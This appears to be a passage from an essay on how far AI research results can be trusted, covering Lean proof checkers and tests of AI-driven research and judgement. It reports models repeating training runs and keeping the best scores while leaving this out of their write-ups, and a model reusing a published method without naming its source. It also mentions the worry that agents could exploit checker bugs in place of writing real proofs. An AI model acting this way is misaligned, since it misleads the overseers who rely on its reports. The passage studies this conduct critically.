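Checkers can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (2026), by the programmer Joachim Breitner, describes a short spike that year, when AI models became very good at finding errors in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check of each proof. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such an error instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, to remove the risk. It comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory,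 that it can't accept a false proof, and it was one of the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The record so far matches the table. On the day Alpöge published his proof, Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been retracted.

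### Research without a checker

Most research has nothing like Lean. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published a test of whether models can invent a new way of training language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The group gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, without internet access, to beat a strong existing method. It compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it.

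Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement SDPO had produced. But it made training much slower, and Sol had apparently copied the useful part from earlier methods. After an adjustment for speed, the part that counted achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both models reported more success than they had. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, though they had written in their notes that this would inflate the results. If a useless method's score varies randomly from run to run, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them. A proof checker would have rejected an equivalent trick in mathematics, but Owen and Bye's colleagues had to find this one by going through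 the work themselves.

Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the original result. Astra's score fits the approximate retrieval explanation fairly well, since it depended on recalling a known method. But if recall were enough, both models should have done better, so part of the difficulty was in implementing the method.

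The test covers only one successful invention. Human researchers try many ideas that never lead to a published improvement, so a typical researcher with the same budget might not have matched SDPO either. The misleading reports are stronger evidence against relying on the models, because a researcher who fails should still report the failure.

Judging other people's ideas is another part of research that is hard to check. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers strongly preferred one, and a model has to pick the preferred proposal in each pair. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with these choices 77% of the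 time, compared with 60% for Claude Fable 5.

Random guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard error of about 5 points, so Fable 5's score is only weak evidence that it can judge proposals at all. But the test measures agreement with a group of experts, who could be wrong about which research will turn out to be useful.

Rather than ask for preferences, *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature of four fields as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. When experts compared proposals and papers without knowing which were which, the AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. This suggests that the models had not simply found good ideas that people had missed, and it is what one would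 expect if models do better when they stay close to existing work. However, the experts judged the chance of success and did not carry out the proposals.

Other tests have been more favourable. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better political science studies than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly don't choose better questions. They also refer to broader analyses in which AI now directs its own experiments better than human experts direct theirs. Models are therefore not always weak at tasks whose answers a computer can't check, and how well they do depends on which part of the research is tested.

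Models might do better in mathematics than in this sort of work for at least two reasons. Developers can reward correct proofs automatically during training, and users can discard incorrect ones afterwards. Neither explanation depends on models reasoning in one field and matching patterns in the other. The weak results also don't come from tests that change a familiar problem but keep its logic the same, so they are not evidence of brittleness.

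Models have similar difficulties with ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two with the highest scores on its index of general capabilities. An employer has good reason to check what such a model produces, even if it could prove a theorem that no employee could.
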